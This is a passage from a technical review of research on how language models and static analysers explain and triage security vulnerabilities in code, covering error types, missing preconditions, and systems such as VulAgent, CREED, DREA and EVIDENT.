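| Trad and colleagues | Function, project name and file name | Descriptions without a verdict | Two reviewers | Visible code supports the description | 98% and almost 100% fully correct |
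| Johnson and colleagues | Semgrep's finding, line and trace | Explanations of Semgrep flags | Four security trainers | Captures the warning and the code's meaning | 90% good or very good |

The results from Johnson and colleagues and Trad and colleagues are therefore compatible with a high lucky hit rate. The results from Lira and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it, because their standard resembles the stricter ones and they took their functions from ReposVul, one of the three collections that Lu and colleagues merged.

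GPT-5 Mini got full marks for correctness on 92% of its explanations in this study, whereas GPT-5.2, a later and larger model from the same company, reached at most 74% in Sun and Meng's study, so better models do not explain the gap between the studies. The programming language does not explain it either, because GPT-5 Mini did equally well on the Python functions alone.

The test's design probably explains some of it. Every function was vulnerable, so there was no penalty for reporting a flaw every time. The model also had to explain where the vulnerability was before giving its verdict, which may have made it more likely to report one. GPT-5 Mini flagged 90% of the Python functions from the code alone, while GPT-5.2 flagged only 42% in Sun and Meng's version of that test.

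The grading may account for more. CVE data describes the cause in less detail than the reference accounts Lu and colleagues used, so a grader could more easily accept a loose match. The prompt did not limit the model to one flaw, and an explanation that lists several is more likely to include the known one. Only one person graded the explanations, so it is unknown whether another grader would have agreed.

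The marks for GPT-4.1 Mini are also hard to reconcile with its verdicts. It flagged 75.6% of the functions from the code alone, so if the graded sample was typical, it called about 61 of the 251 functions "not vulnerable". An explanation of why vulnerable code is secure should get zero for correctness, but only 17 explanations got zero. Lira and colleagues don't explain this. The sample may have contained mostly functions that the model had flagged, or the practitioner may have given credit despite a wrong verdict. Until someone regrades the explanations, the 93.6% looks more like an upper estimate than a typical result.

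More graders would help, but several people can still agree on a mistake. In the study by Steenhoek and colleagues, three researchers rated each response. One response was about code that limits two numbers to 32,766, adds one to each, then multiplies them together and by the size of a pointer. GPT-4 warned that the result could overflow a 32-bit integer, and the paper presents this warning as an example of GPT-4 misunderstanding arithmetic.

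On a machine with 8-byte pointers, however, the largest result is 32,767 × 32,767 × 8 = 8,589,410,312, which is about twice the 32-bit limit. The number wraps around to 0xfff80008, the value the researchers calculated. GPT-4's arithmetic was therefore right for such machines, though whether the wraparound causes harm depends on the function that receives the number.

### Twelve kinds of mistake

Lu and colleagues checked 400 outputs by hand and sorted the mistakes into 12 kinds, which the table describes.

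| Group | Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Wrong focus | The explanation concentrates on code that has nothing to do with the flaw. |
| Understanding of code | Data flow | The model loses track of where a value comes from or what changes it along the way. |
| Understanding of code | Control flow | The model misjudges which code can run, or when a loop ends. |
| Understanding of code | Within a function | The model misreads a local calculation or operation. |
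| Understanding of code | Between functions | The model misreads what another function or an outside system does. |
| Logic | Incomplete evidence | The explanation ignores code that contradicts it, such as an existing check. |
| Logic | Spurious cause | The explanation treats a superficial feature as the root cause. |
| Logic | Flawed premise | The explanation assumes something false about the environment, the source of the data, or how a library behaves. |
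| Logic | Contradiction | Two statements in the explanation cannot both be true. |
| Text generation | Invention | The explanation mentions variables, calls or other things that do not exist. |
| Text generation | Over-inference | The explanation builds an elaborate or practically impossible attack on weak clues. |
| Text generation | Redundancy | The explanation repeats stock phrases that do not support the argument. |

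The `publish` function in Sun and Meng's benchmark, which makes a draft record public, can illustrate wrong focus. It checks whether the user may publish drafts in general, but not whether they may publish this particular draft. By default, anyone passes the general check. A later line validates the draft. An explanation that focused on that line would be about the wrong code, because the attack works with a valid draft.

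Ullah and colleagues give an older example of a model misunderstanding how two functions work together. One function prepares a database query for a login page and returns the query and the user's details separately. The other passes both to a library, which combines them safely. GPT-4 reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert their own database commands. It missed that the user's details never become part of the query text.

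The explanation that attributed the memcached flaw to the notorious `sprintf` looks like an example of spurious cause. Ullah and colleagues also found a contradiction in a response from an early Google model. The response contained a warning that an attacker might be able to inject a command because the code blocked semicolons but not other special characters, followed by the conclusion that the code was safe from command injection.

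*VULREAD* by Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues (2026) gives an example of an invented explanation. A small model correctly flagged a function with a memory leak, but its explanation described a use-after-free and cited a CVE record unrelated to the code.

Inventions like this are easy to notice, but other errors are more common. GPT-5 sorted all 2,846 mismatched outputs in Lu and colleagues' study into the 12 kinds, and its labels agreed fairly well with labels people had assigned. Misunderstandings of code and faulty logic were the most common groups for every model. DeepSeek-V3 ignored contrary evidence in 109 of its 456 outputs, while Grok 4 invented something in 21. Checking that the variables and functions in an explanation exist will therefore miss most of the errors.

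One mistake in an explanation often leads to another. A model may misread a condition, conclude that the code can reach a dangerous line, and then ignore the check that prevents it. The later steps can look reasonable, so a reader has to check the code to find the first mistake.

These counts cover wrong reasoning in general. Only 725 of the 2,846 outputs had a correct verdict, and the rest include false alarms and missed flaws. Correct flags with wrong explanations may have a different mix of errors. For instance, ignoring an existing check is an obvious way to produce a false alarm on patched code.

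### Falling back on common explanations

Sun and Meng read the judge's comments on the explanations it had rejected and found that the models often gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the actual flaw was. They call this the dominant reasoning error in all three models but do not say how many explanations it affected.

Poor input validation is a plausible explanation for a flaw in almost any function, because most attacks involve outside input. But this explanation may lead to the wrong repair. In the `publish` example, a developer might add a check that the draft's identifier has the right format. An attacker could still publish someone else's draft, because its identifier would pass the check.

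Mukhtar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the CWE types that models named. When the real type was rare, the explanations tended to name a common or closely related type instead. The researchers tested small open models with seven or eight billion parameters and counted an explanation as correct if it named the CWE type on record.

One of the models was trained with R2Vul, a method that uses pairs of sound and deliberately flawed explanations. On a dataset with 267 CWE types, its F1 score was 69% for telling vulnerable code from safe code, but about 7% for naming the CWE type. Mukhtar and colleagues then trained and prompted a model with a map linking code elements to related CWE types. This raised the scores to 77% and 25%.

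Wrong or overly broad labels probably lower these scores, but they cannot fully explain a score of 7%. Larger models may do better. Although R2Vul trained its model to prefer sound explanations, the model still could not reliably name the weaknesses it flagged.

The training material may have taught the model to invent details. R2Vul's example explanations often cited CVE records, but Mukhtar and colleagues found that the identifiers were consistently made up. They hid the identifiers before training their own model.

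A generic explanation is also hard to disprove from the flagged function alone. If the stated defect is missing validation, the function may contain no check, but another part of the program may have checked the input before the function runs.

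## Preconditions that explanations take for granted

An explanation of a single function usually rests on an assumption about the program's state when the function starts. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example, a function called `deref` that only writes the number 10 to the address it receives. The claim that `deref` has a null pointer flaw means that the program crashes if a caller passes a null address.

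That conditional is true of `deref` in any program, but a program that contains `deref` may never pass it a null address. Let $B$ be the set of starting states in which a function fails, and let $R$ be the set of starting states that real runs of the program can produce. The program has the flaw only if the two sets overlap:

$$R \cap B \neq \varnothing$$

A model that sees only the function can often work out much of $B$. But $R$ depends on the rest of the program, on its configuration and on who supplies its input. So an explanation can describe $B$ accurately even when the flag is a false alarm.

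Le and colleagues call an error in a function latent if it depends on how other code calls the function, and manifest if it can happen whatever the caller does. They found a latent error in `chopup_args`, a function in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. The function requests memory for a list and writes to the list without checking that the request succeeded. It makes the request only if a field called `count` is zero, so a caller that always sets `count` to another value avoids the error. But Le and colleagues show that the program's `main` function sets `count` to zero before calling `chopup_args`, so the error is manifest in `main`.

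### Confirming a flaw and dismissing one

One real run that reaches the failure is enough to confirm a flaw, so a plausible explanation of one path can lead to a confirmation if a test then shows that the path is real. The same kind of explanation cannot justify dismissing a flag, because that requires ruling out every run that reaches the failure.

In practice nobody knows $R$ exactly, so an auditor works with an estimate, $\hat{R}$. If $\hat{R}$ includes states that never occur, an overlap with $B$ may be a false alarm. If it omits states that do occur, the lack of an overlap may hide a real flaw. To dismiss a flag safely, the auditor needs an estimate that contains all of $R$, but to confirm one, they need only a single state in $B$ that is certainly in $R$.

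In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models dismiss flags. They used 200 static analysis warnings about Android drivers, the parts of the operating system's core (the kernel) that control hardware. Forty were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. GPT-5.5 made the final decision in both BugLens, a system that specialises in filtering such warnings, and Codex, a coding agent that could search the whole kernel source.

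| System | False alarms dismissed, out of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, out of 40 | Share of dismissals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 10% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 13% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 8% |

The extra instruction helped and barely increased false alarms. But the cautious version of Codex still dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs, even though it could keep warnings in uncertain cases.

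Overall accuracy hides this problem. The researchers' own system, which leaves the final decision to a program analysis tool, dismissed 102 false alarms and no real bugs. Its accuracy was still lower than that of the cautious Codex, 71% against 76%, because accuracy counts an unnecessary warning the same as a missed bug.

*Mizzle* (2026) proposes that a model should also have to prove its confirmations, by supplying a formal, step-by-step derivation with each bug report.

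### Assuming that nothing checks the input

If a model has no information about a function's callers, it may treat every input as possible. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this leads to wrong explanations. Its example is CVE-2017-7875, a vulnerability in a function that assembles a message from 12-byte pieces and keeps the running length in a 16-bit number. When the length passes 65,535, it wraps around to a small value, so the function requests too little memory and writes past the end of it. The patch stores the length in a larger type.

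GPT-4o flagged the patched function on the grounds that `erealloc`, the helper that requests the memory, might return null. `erealloc` actually ends the program if it cannot get the memory, but the prompt did not include its code. The researchers consider the explanation reasonable given the code in the prompt, and say that a human expert could not have judged the function reliably either.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the vulnerable version together with the code of `erealloc`. This time it warned that an incoming piece might be shorter than 12 bytes. According to the researchers, the function can rely on the pieces being long enough, so GPT-4o was right to flag the code only by luck. Adding the code of `erealloc` could not have prevented the mistake, because whatever sends the pieces guarantees their length.

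Traditional tools make the same kind of mistake. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran the static analysis tool CodeQL on gpac, a multimedia project, and got 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers. Of these, 4,827 came from a single convention, in which callers don't check for null because the functions they call guarantee never to return it when used as intended. An older tool, UC-KLEE, reported 474 errors in a version of OpenSSL, of which Le and colleagues counted only 11 as real.

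Ignoring all such reports would be a mistake, though. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux function, `put_busid_priv`, that releases a lock belonging to the record it receives. Like `deref`, it does not check for null, and nothing in its code suggests that it needs to. The missing check is a defect only because the driver's error-handling code sometimes calls the function with a null address, which crashes the kernel. The patch for this bug, CVE-2018-5814, adds the check.

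### Assuming that a check is sufficient

The opposite mistake is to see a check and conclude that the code is safe. Li, Zhou and colleagues found an example in an Android audio driver. A function copies numbers from a user's program into `items`, an array of 16 elements numbered 0 to 15. The user's first number sets the limit of the copying loop. Just before the loop, the function returns an error if this number is greater than 16. The loop starts at element 1 and stops before it reaches the limit, so with a limit of 16, the last element written is 15, and the check seems exactly right.

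However, the user's number is a signed 64-bit integer, and after the check the function stores it in a 32-bit integer, `n`. This keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which amounts to adding or subtracting $2^{32}$ until the result fits. Suppose the user supplies $-(2^{32} - 17)$, or −4,294,967,279. This is far below 16, so it passes the check. The conversion then gives

$$n = -(2^{32} - 17) + 2^{32} = 17$$

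and the loop goes on to write `items[16]`, which is past the end of the array.

| Number supplied | Passes the check? | Value of `n` | Last element written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 17 | No | – | None |
| −5 | Yes | −5 | None |
| $-(2^{32} - 17)$ | Yes | 17 | 16, past the end |
| $-(2^{32} - 100)$ | Yes | 100 | 99, past the end |

An ordinary negative number such as −5 is harmless, so a quick test with negative input could miss the bug. The user also supplies the values the loop writes, which gives an attacker some control over what is written beyond the array. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug, although the vendor had a patch for it.

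*A View from the Bridge* (Sotiropoulos, Alexopoulos and Mitropoulos, 2026) studies C and C++ code that Python and JavaScript programs call, and defines when a check on a value's type protects a later operation. The operation must run only when the check succeeds, and every value that passes must be safe for that operation. This definition also helps with cases like the audio driver, where the first condition holds but the second does not.

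Canvas is a JavaScript drawing package with more than 40 million downloads a month. Its C++ code treats a value as a drawing context after checking only that it is an object. A script can crash the program by replacing the context with an empty object and changing the width of the canvas. Weak checks like this accounted for 38% of the errors that the researchers found in function arguments. In all these cases, an explanation that says "the code checks the object" would be true but would not show that the code is safe.

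A check can also test the wrong thing. The `publish` function from the previous section (CVE-2021-43781) is in the Python package invenio-drafts-resources. The function's general permission check, `require_permission(identity, "publish")`, does not take the draft as an argument.

Most of the evidence for the flaw is in other code. Sun and Meng point out that the functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts all pass the draft to the permission check. The patch looks up the draft first and adds `record=draft` to the call. An explanation of why the patched function is safe also has a precondition, presumably that the site's policy takes the draft's owner into account. A policy that admits everyone would give the same result without the draft.

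People also rely on checks that turn out not to apply. Le and colleagues told OpenSSL's maintainers about a function that used newly allocated memory without checking that the allocation had succeeded. A maintainer replied that this was a false positive, because the helper `app_malloc` ends the program if an allocation fails. But OpenSSL had two functions with that name, and the one in the reported trace returned null instead. The maintainer then accepted the report and changed that version to end the program as well.

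### How often one function is enough

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) measured how often a function's own code is enough to determine whether it is vulnerable. Two security researchers independently examined 300 functions labelled "vulnerable", 100 from each of three popular datasets, along with their patches. They concluded that only 151 had caused a vulnerability. The patches had changed many of the others only because of a fix elsewhere, or for unrelated reasons such as tidying up.

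All 151 vulnerabilities depended on something outside the function.

| What the vulnerability depended on | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other functions, such as what a called function can return | 73 | 48% |
| Arguments that callers pass in | 64 | 42% |
| Global variables and build settings | 9 | 6% |
| Definitions of data types | 3 | 2% |
| The environment, such as which files exist | 2 | 1% |

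One of these functions, from the machine learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides by an argument called `num_splits`. It crashes if the argument is zero, but nothing in the function shows whether that can happen, since every caller might check the argument first.

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled "secure" and tried to invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable, succeeding for 82. The use of imaginary code limits what this result shows. Almost any C function that takes an address will fail if the address is bad, and an experienced reader may still guess correctly from the names and conventions in the code whether a function is secure. The study does establish that judging a function on its own means guessing about its callers and helpers.

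A model can make that guess without analysing the code. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears in a function. On one dataset its F1 score was 86%, against 96% for the best published method. It did much worse on another dataset, where the scores were 11% and 48%.

A more recent estimate is lower. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of its confirmed defect, and asked whether the code alone was enough to reach the right verdict. Opus 4.8 judged that 99 of the functions (71.7%) required evidence from elsewhere. For 60% of the 99, that evidence was in a function the code calls, for 19% it was in validation by a caller, and for the rest it was in earlier data flow, type definitions or global constants.

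The summary probably explains part of the gap between 72% and 100%, because a function looks more self-explanatory to someone who already knows what is wrong with it. Opus 4.8 also did the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, both studies suggest that checking the callers is not enough. Caller-side validation decided only about 19 of the 138 cases, while called functions were the largest category in both studies.

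Some cases need several pieces of outside evidence. In the communications library PJSIP, `pj_scan_get_char` reads the next character of a message without checking whether the message has ended. To see that this is a real flaw (CVE-2022-21723), a reader needs both the caller, which can move past the end of a malformed message, and the definition of the structure that holds the message.

Giving models more code helps, though it is unclear how much. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave 13 models only the function, most were right 50 to 55% of the time, about as often as by guessing. With called functions, type definitions and other context, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67%. But the researchers had also marked the relevant lines and changed the scoring, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the extra context.

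The models also misjudged checks they had identified. The researchers looked at 21 patched functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged and a related model, DeepSeek-V3, correctly cleared. In 19 of them, DeepSeek-R1 identified the fix but treated it as insufficient.

Extra code could distract older models. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, two small models became slightly less accurate in all six tests when the researchers simply appended callers, called functions and global variables. Those models could read only about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

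### False alarms in whole projects

Tools that can search a whole project should have fewer problems with missing context. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this with five specialised language-model tools, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and four traditional tools. They ran the tools on 24 open-source projects and modules. Of the 6,442 warnings they examined, 5,896 were false alarms.

The researchers worked out a list of causes from 355 warnings that they inspected by hand. Codex then assigned a main cause to each false alarm, and a manual check of 425 assignments found about 88% of them right. Three causes account for most of the total:

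- In 3,734 cases (63%), the tool misunderstood what a piece of code does. For example, one model took a variable named `new` for newly requested memory that might be null.
- In 861 cases (15%), the tool did not follow the data far enough through other functions or files. Claude Code reported a memory leak in a Linux function that returns early without releasing some memory, but the function's caller releases it.
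- In 543 cases (9%), the tool overlooked a check, a clean-up step or something else that made the code safe.

The table shows these causes for the traditional tools and for some of the tools based on language models.

| Tool | False alarms examined | Misunderstood code | Did not look far enough | Overlooked a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (traditional) | 704 | 16% | 36% | 9% |
| Clang Static Analyzer (traditional) | 295 | 29% | 29% | 4% |
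| Semgrep (traditional) | 345 | 49% | 27% | 17% |
| SpotBugs (traditional) | 544 | 65% | 18% | 9% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 395 | 75% | 9% | 4% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 211 | 55% | 5% | 21% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 103 | 42% | 19% | 18% |

Missing context caused a larger share of the false alarms from CodeQL than from Claude Code, so the problem is not limited to language models. Overlooked safeguards were also a common cause for tools with and without language models, but they accounted for an especially large share of the false alarms from IRIS and Claude Code.

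The rows are more informative than the overall percentages because IRIS with GPT-4, an older version that the table leaves out, produced 1,640 of the 3,734 misunderstandings. If a tool had both misunderstood a piece of code and missed a check in a caller, the researchers counted only the misunderstanding. The shares for missing context and overlooked safeguards therefore probably underestimate how often wrong preconditions were involved.

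Claude Code could open any file in the project, so when it missed a caller's clean-up code, it either had not looked or had not understood what it found. Codex searched more, making about 32 tool calls for each warning it reported, compared with 21 for Claude Code. In the C and C++ projects, 9% of Codex's warnings were false, compared with 74% of Claude Code's. The extra searching may not explain this difference, because the two agents used different models. Codex also reported only 22 warnings in those projects.

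### Who controls the input

Even a complete search of the code may not show which inputs are possible, because that also depends on who the attacker is. A trust boundary is the point where data passes from someone the program does not trust into code that relies on it. Any explanation depends on an assumption about where this boundary lies, and that assumption is often unstated.

Li, Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume that users' programs may be hostile and that the kernel is intact. The number that a user sends to the audio driver can therefore be any 64-bit integer, even though normal programs send values between 0 and 16, but the addresses that the kernel sets up are valid. If an explanation requires an attacker who can change those addresses, that attacker already controls the kernel and has little to gain from the flaw.

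Sotiropoulos and colleagues place the boundary between a script and the C or C++ code it calls, and assume that a script can pass any value. A package may check values in Python or JavaScript first, but a script can often bypass those checks. The assumption is sensible for finding errors, but it does not make every error a vulnerability, because that depends on who writes the script.

Whether the crash in canvas is a vulnerability depends on who writes the scripts. If a company's own developers write all of them, the crash is a bug that one of them might trigger by accident, but a developer who wanted to stop the program could do so anyway. If an online service runs drawing scripts sent in by strangers, any of them could crash the process and interrupt the service for other people, so the same C++ code is a vulnerability. A report that says only "an attacker can pass an empty object" is accurate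 for the online service but misleading for the company.

Whether a flaw exists can also depend on how the program is built. Risse and colleagues describe a flaw in the image library JasPer, CVE-2014-8158, that depends on a line the compiler includes only under certain build settings. The audio driver's flaw depends on the processor. On 32-bit Linux, the user's number would already be 32 bits, so storing it in `n` would not change it, and the check against 16 would be enough.

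## Checking assumed preconditions against the rest of the program

An auditor can often test an explanation's preconditions by reading the flagged function's callers, the functions it calls and the build settings. Researchers have tried four ways to automate this with a language model. The model can compare each assumption with nearby code, state the assumptions for someone else to check, search the whole project for evidence, or set up the problem so that a program analysis tool can determine whether the assumptions hold.

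### Listing and testing assumptions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulAgent*, divide the work among several agents, which are separate prompts to the same language model. The system receives one function with numbered lines and, where possible, information about the surrounding code from Joern. It then works in four steps:

1. Specialised agents look for different kinds of flaw, such as memory errors or missing permission checks. They report anything suspicious, and another agent merges the duplicates.
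2. A planning agent turns each report into a hypothesis with a CWE type, a trigger path and a list of assumptions. If the path runs into a check, the agent may not drop the path. It adds the condition to the list of assumptions.
3. A pruning agent compares each assumption with the surrounding code and labels it plausible, contradicted or unknown. It rejects the hypothesis if the path depends on a contradicted assumption.
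4. A final agent keeps the hypothesis unless some protection blocks every feasible route to the dangerous operation.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the third step with a function that copies text using `strcpy`, which has no length limit. The hypothesis assumes that the text can be too long for the buffer. One caller returns early if the text is longer than 256 characters, so the pruning agent labels the assumption contradicted and rejects the hypothesis.

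That rejection is safe only under two further conditions. The buffer must hold at least 257 bytes, because `strcpy` also copies an end-of-text marker, and every other caller must limit the length too. The example has a second caller, but Wang and colleagues mention a check only in the first. If the second caller passes on text of any length, the flaw is real. The example is only a sketch, but a model could make the same mistake in a real program, because the third step as they describe it doesn't require evidence from every caller.

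The method worked well on `search_make_new`, a function in the networking library libevent that joins a host name to a domain suffix. VulTrial, an earlier system whose agents debate as if in a courtroom, reported five flaws in the function, all of them false. One was a null pointer, although the function checks for null right after requesting the memory. VulAgent's first agents suggested similar flaws, but its later agents rejected them all. Some of those rejections depended on code outside the function. For example, the later agents found that an attacker cannot control the list of suffixes.

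Wang and colleagues compared VulAgent and VulTrial on patched pairs, using GPT-4o for both. A pair counts as correct if the system flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. On 435 pairs from the PrimeVul dataset, VulAgent got 26.6% right and VulTrial 18.6%. VulAgent flagged 36.7% of the patched functions, and VulTrial flagged 52.6%. On a smaller dataset, SVEN, VulAgent got 26.5% of the pairs right and VulTrial 4.8%. These scores measure only verdicts, so they do not show how often the surviving hypothesis described the real defect.

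The surrounding code explains only part of the improvement. Without it, VulAgent still got 20.5% of the SVEN pairs right.

Another test on SVEN isolated the checking steps. The researchers gave each method the same code and the true CWE type, so the methods differed only in how they reached a verdict. The published percentages correspond to the following counts out of 83 pairs.

| Method | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Correct pairs |
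|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 61 | 41 | 30 |
| VulTrial's debate | 48 | 33 | 21 |
| VulAgent's checks | 36 | 17 | 20 |

Compared with the direct judgement, VulAgent flagged 24 fewer patched functions but also 25 fewer vulnerable ones. Its flags were more often correct (68% instead of 60%), but it got fewer pairs right. Wang and colleagues emphasise the drop in false alarms and the nearly unchanged accuracy. For someone who wants to find vulnerabilities, losing 25 of 61 correct flags is a serious drawback. Newer models may judge assumptions better than those in this study.

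VulAgent has the opposite problem when evidence is missing, because it keeps a flag if nothing contradicts the assumption behind it. For SQL injection, where the protection is often in another part of the program, it flagged every vulnerable function in SVEN but also 80% of the patched ones.

### Reporting the conditions with the finding

CREED, the system in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (October 2026), gives a model a single function and one prompt, and reports each possible flaw with the conditions under which it would occur. It does not try to determine whether those conditions hold.

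The model first lists what the code does, from single operations to the purpose of the whole function. For each action, it infers what the developer must have assumed. It then assesses whether that assumption is reasonable by ordinary security standards and identifies when it would be false.

One example is a sign-in function (CVE-2026-25222) that lets attackers find out which email addresses have accounts by timing its responses. The function hashes the password only if the account exists, so it takes longer to respond when the address is valid. It returns the same error for an unknown address and a wrong password, and the developer apparently believed this would hide which addresses have accounts. That was a reasonable belief, since identical errors are standard practice.

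In another example, the function `cancel` stops a pending payment after checking only the payment's status and the website it belongs to (CVE-2026-2010). CREED infers the belief that a matching site is enough to authorize the cancellation, and labels it unreasonable because one user of the site could cancel another's payment. The researchers argue that code built on an unreasonable belief is vulnerable in any context. That seems too strong, because a caller could confirm who owns the payment before calling `cancel`.

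Even when an assumed precondition is reasonable, the finding remains conditional until someone checks that precondition against the callers, the called functions and the application's own rules.

The researchers count a vulnerability towards recall only if at least one finding correctly explains it. They also measure overhead, the number of findings a person would have to read for each vulnerability explained:

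$$ \text{overhead} = \frac{\text{all findings}}{\text{known vulnerabilities explained}}$$

CREED was tested with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 vulnerable functions from CVE records disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. A finding matched if its cause and conditions agreed with the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. CREED explained 39 of the 50 flaws (78% recall) and produced 310 findings, or 7.9 per flaw explained. The same model with extended reasoning and a general request to find vulnerabilities explained 34 and produced 11.3 findings per flaw explained. A lead of five could be chance, but CREED also reported the known flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the patched one in 33 of 50 cases, compared with 27 for the best alternative.

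The overhead overstates wasted effort because it includes findings that describe real vulnerabilities other than the known flaw. The researchers checked the first finding for each function by hand. Of these 50 findings, 23 described the known flaw, 14 described other real vulnerabilities, and 13 were false alarms. In ten of the false alarms, a fifth of all the findings checked, CREED had correctly identified the condition within the function, but a caller or a called function prevented it from occurring. In the other three, CREED had missed a constraint inside the function.

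A conditional finding is useful only if someone checks the condition. When CREED replaced VulTrial's first agent and the remaining agents were left to do that check by debating its findings, the overhead fell to 2.8, but the number of known flaws explained dropped from 39 to 18.

Some conditions depend on facts that are not in the code. CREED missed CVE-2026-32761, which let users of a file-sharing program share files they were not allowed to download. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the program's owners intend the sharing permission to allow.

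### Fetching more code

DREA, Sun and Meng's system for Python projects, uses two agents to search for the missing evidence before it decides. The planner, a strong model, reads the flagged function, forms a hypothesis and requests specific evidence, such as the function's callers or the code that validates its input. The explorer, a smaller model, can list folders and find, search and read files. It reports relevant code and observations but may not give a verdict.

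The planner revises its hypothesis after each report, and a typical case takes about ten rounds. It must describe a plausible path from an attacker's input to the harm before calling a function vulnerable, or argue that adequate protections exist before calling it safe. In the `publish` case, this search found the related functions and the default policy that reveal the flaw.

DREA raised the share of correct pairs for all three models that Sun and Meng tested, compared with the same models given only the function. The share rose from 19% to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 26% to 34% for GLM-4.7 and from 21% to 30% for GPT-5.2.

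Access to more code does not fully explain the gain. Sun and Meng also tried giving DeepSeek-V3.2 the whole file, and letting a single agent search the project.

| Method | Vulnerable functions flagged, out of 100 | Patched functions flagged, out of 100 | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 39 | 32 | 19 |
| Whole file | 57 | 41 | 26 |
| One agent searching the project | 73 | 64 | 24 |
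| DREA | 80 | 45 | 42 |

The single agent had the same search tools as DREA's explorer but flagged most functions, patched or not. It processed about 442,000 tokens per function, while DREA's planner processed 88,000 because the explorer had condensed its findings. Sun and Meng suspect that the raw code overwhelmed the single agent, but they can't be sure because DREA's explorer was a different model.

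Even so, DREA's lucky hit rate did not fall, probably in part because the additional flags involved harder flaws. With DeepSeek-V3.2, DREA produced 41 more flags on vulnerable code but only 13 more correct explanations.

This design can also produce the same mistakes. The explorer may return accurate facts that the planner connects to the wrong cause, and no separate step tests whether the final explanation follows from the evidence. Longer searches did not solve this. DREA used an average of 1.70 million tokens on the vulnerable functions it missed and 1.24 million on those it found, with about the same number of requests. Sun and Meng conclude that long searches indicate a difficult case, and that the main limit is the model's reasoning.

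Sun and colleagues tested two general coding agents, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on the ChainVul benchmark and recorded which key statements the agents had read. On average, the agents had read 95.6% of the key statements for vulnerabilities they found and still 87.2% for those they missed.

Overlooked code is unlikely to explain most of the failures, although an average of 87.2% can hide important gaps. If every missed flaw had three key statements, for example, the agents could have overlooked one of them in 38% of the cases, and that one might have been decisive. But in a second experiment, Sun and colleagues blanked out all the irrelevant code in each project and told the agents where to find the rest, and the agents improved only marginally.

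When models could not search for missing code, supplying it raised F1 scores by 7.5 to 13 percentage points for flaws that extended beyond the code changed by the patch. Once a model has the relevant code, most of its remaining errors are in how it uses that code.

Training can improve a model's choice of evidence. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that queries a map of how a project's code fits together, then cites the entries that support its verdict. During training, the model earned part of its reward for citing the same entries as a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. Adding this reward raised the share of correct pairs from 28.9% to 37.8%, while the average number of searches per function fell from 4.6 to 4.3. This result covers only verdicts, and two models can cite the same evidence but give different causes.

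### Leaving the decision to a sound analyser

In all the methods so far, a language model or a person decides whether a precondition holds. Li, Zhou and colleagues instead use Frama-C/Eva, a program analysis tool for C. Eva is sound, meaning its analysis covers every possible run of the code it receives, so any error it rules out cannot occur in that code. The analysis may also include runs that could never happen, so an error it reports may be a false alarm.

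Precise analysis of an entire operating system kernel is impractical. The researchers' system, EVIDENT, therefore has a language model write a harness, a small program that sets up the state in which a piece of code runs. The process is as follows:

1. EVIDENT starts with a warning from a static analysis tool. The warning gives the untrusted source, the steps by which data travels from it, the chain of function calls and the operation that might fail.
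2. The model chooses a function in that chain as the starting point, creates the objects it needs and connects them. For numerical inputs it may not choose values. It must use a command called `abstract_value`, which stands for every value that the variable's type allows.
3. Automatic checks look for mistakes in the harness. If they find one, the model can try to repair it.
4. Eva analyses the harness together with the real driver code. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness has passed the checks and Eva rules out the reported error. Otherwise the warning stays.

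One case shows why this division of labour helps. A function in an audio driver reads a number from the user and copies that many pairs of values into two arrays. One named constant sets the highest number the function accepts, and another sets the size of the arrays. GPT-5.4 mini, running in the warning filter BugLens, identified the need to compare the two constants but never looked up their values, so it kept the warning. In EVIDENT, the same model only had to write the harness. Eva then found that both constants were 18 and ruled out the overflow.

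#### How a harness can hide a false assumption

A harness can contain the same false assumption as a written explanation. In the audio-driver example from the previous section, a model might write the normal range of 0 to 16 into the harness, leaving out the large negative number that passes the driver's check and causes the overflow. Eva would then correctly rule out the overflow for the harness, even though it can still happen in the driver.

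The requirement can be stated in the notation of the previous section, where $R$ is the set of starting states that real runs can produce and $B$ is the set of states that lead to the failure. The harness supplies an estimate, $\hat{R}$. A dismissal is safe only if

$$R \cap B \neq \varnothing \implies \hat{R} \cap B \neq \varnothing$$

The harness must be able to fail in the reported way if the real program can. Proving this would require analyzing the whole program, which the harness was supposed to avoid. EVIDENT instead checks for three common mistakes, all found in harnesses written by models.

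| Check | Example of a mistake | What passing does not prove |
|---|---|---|
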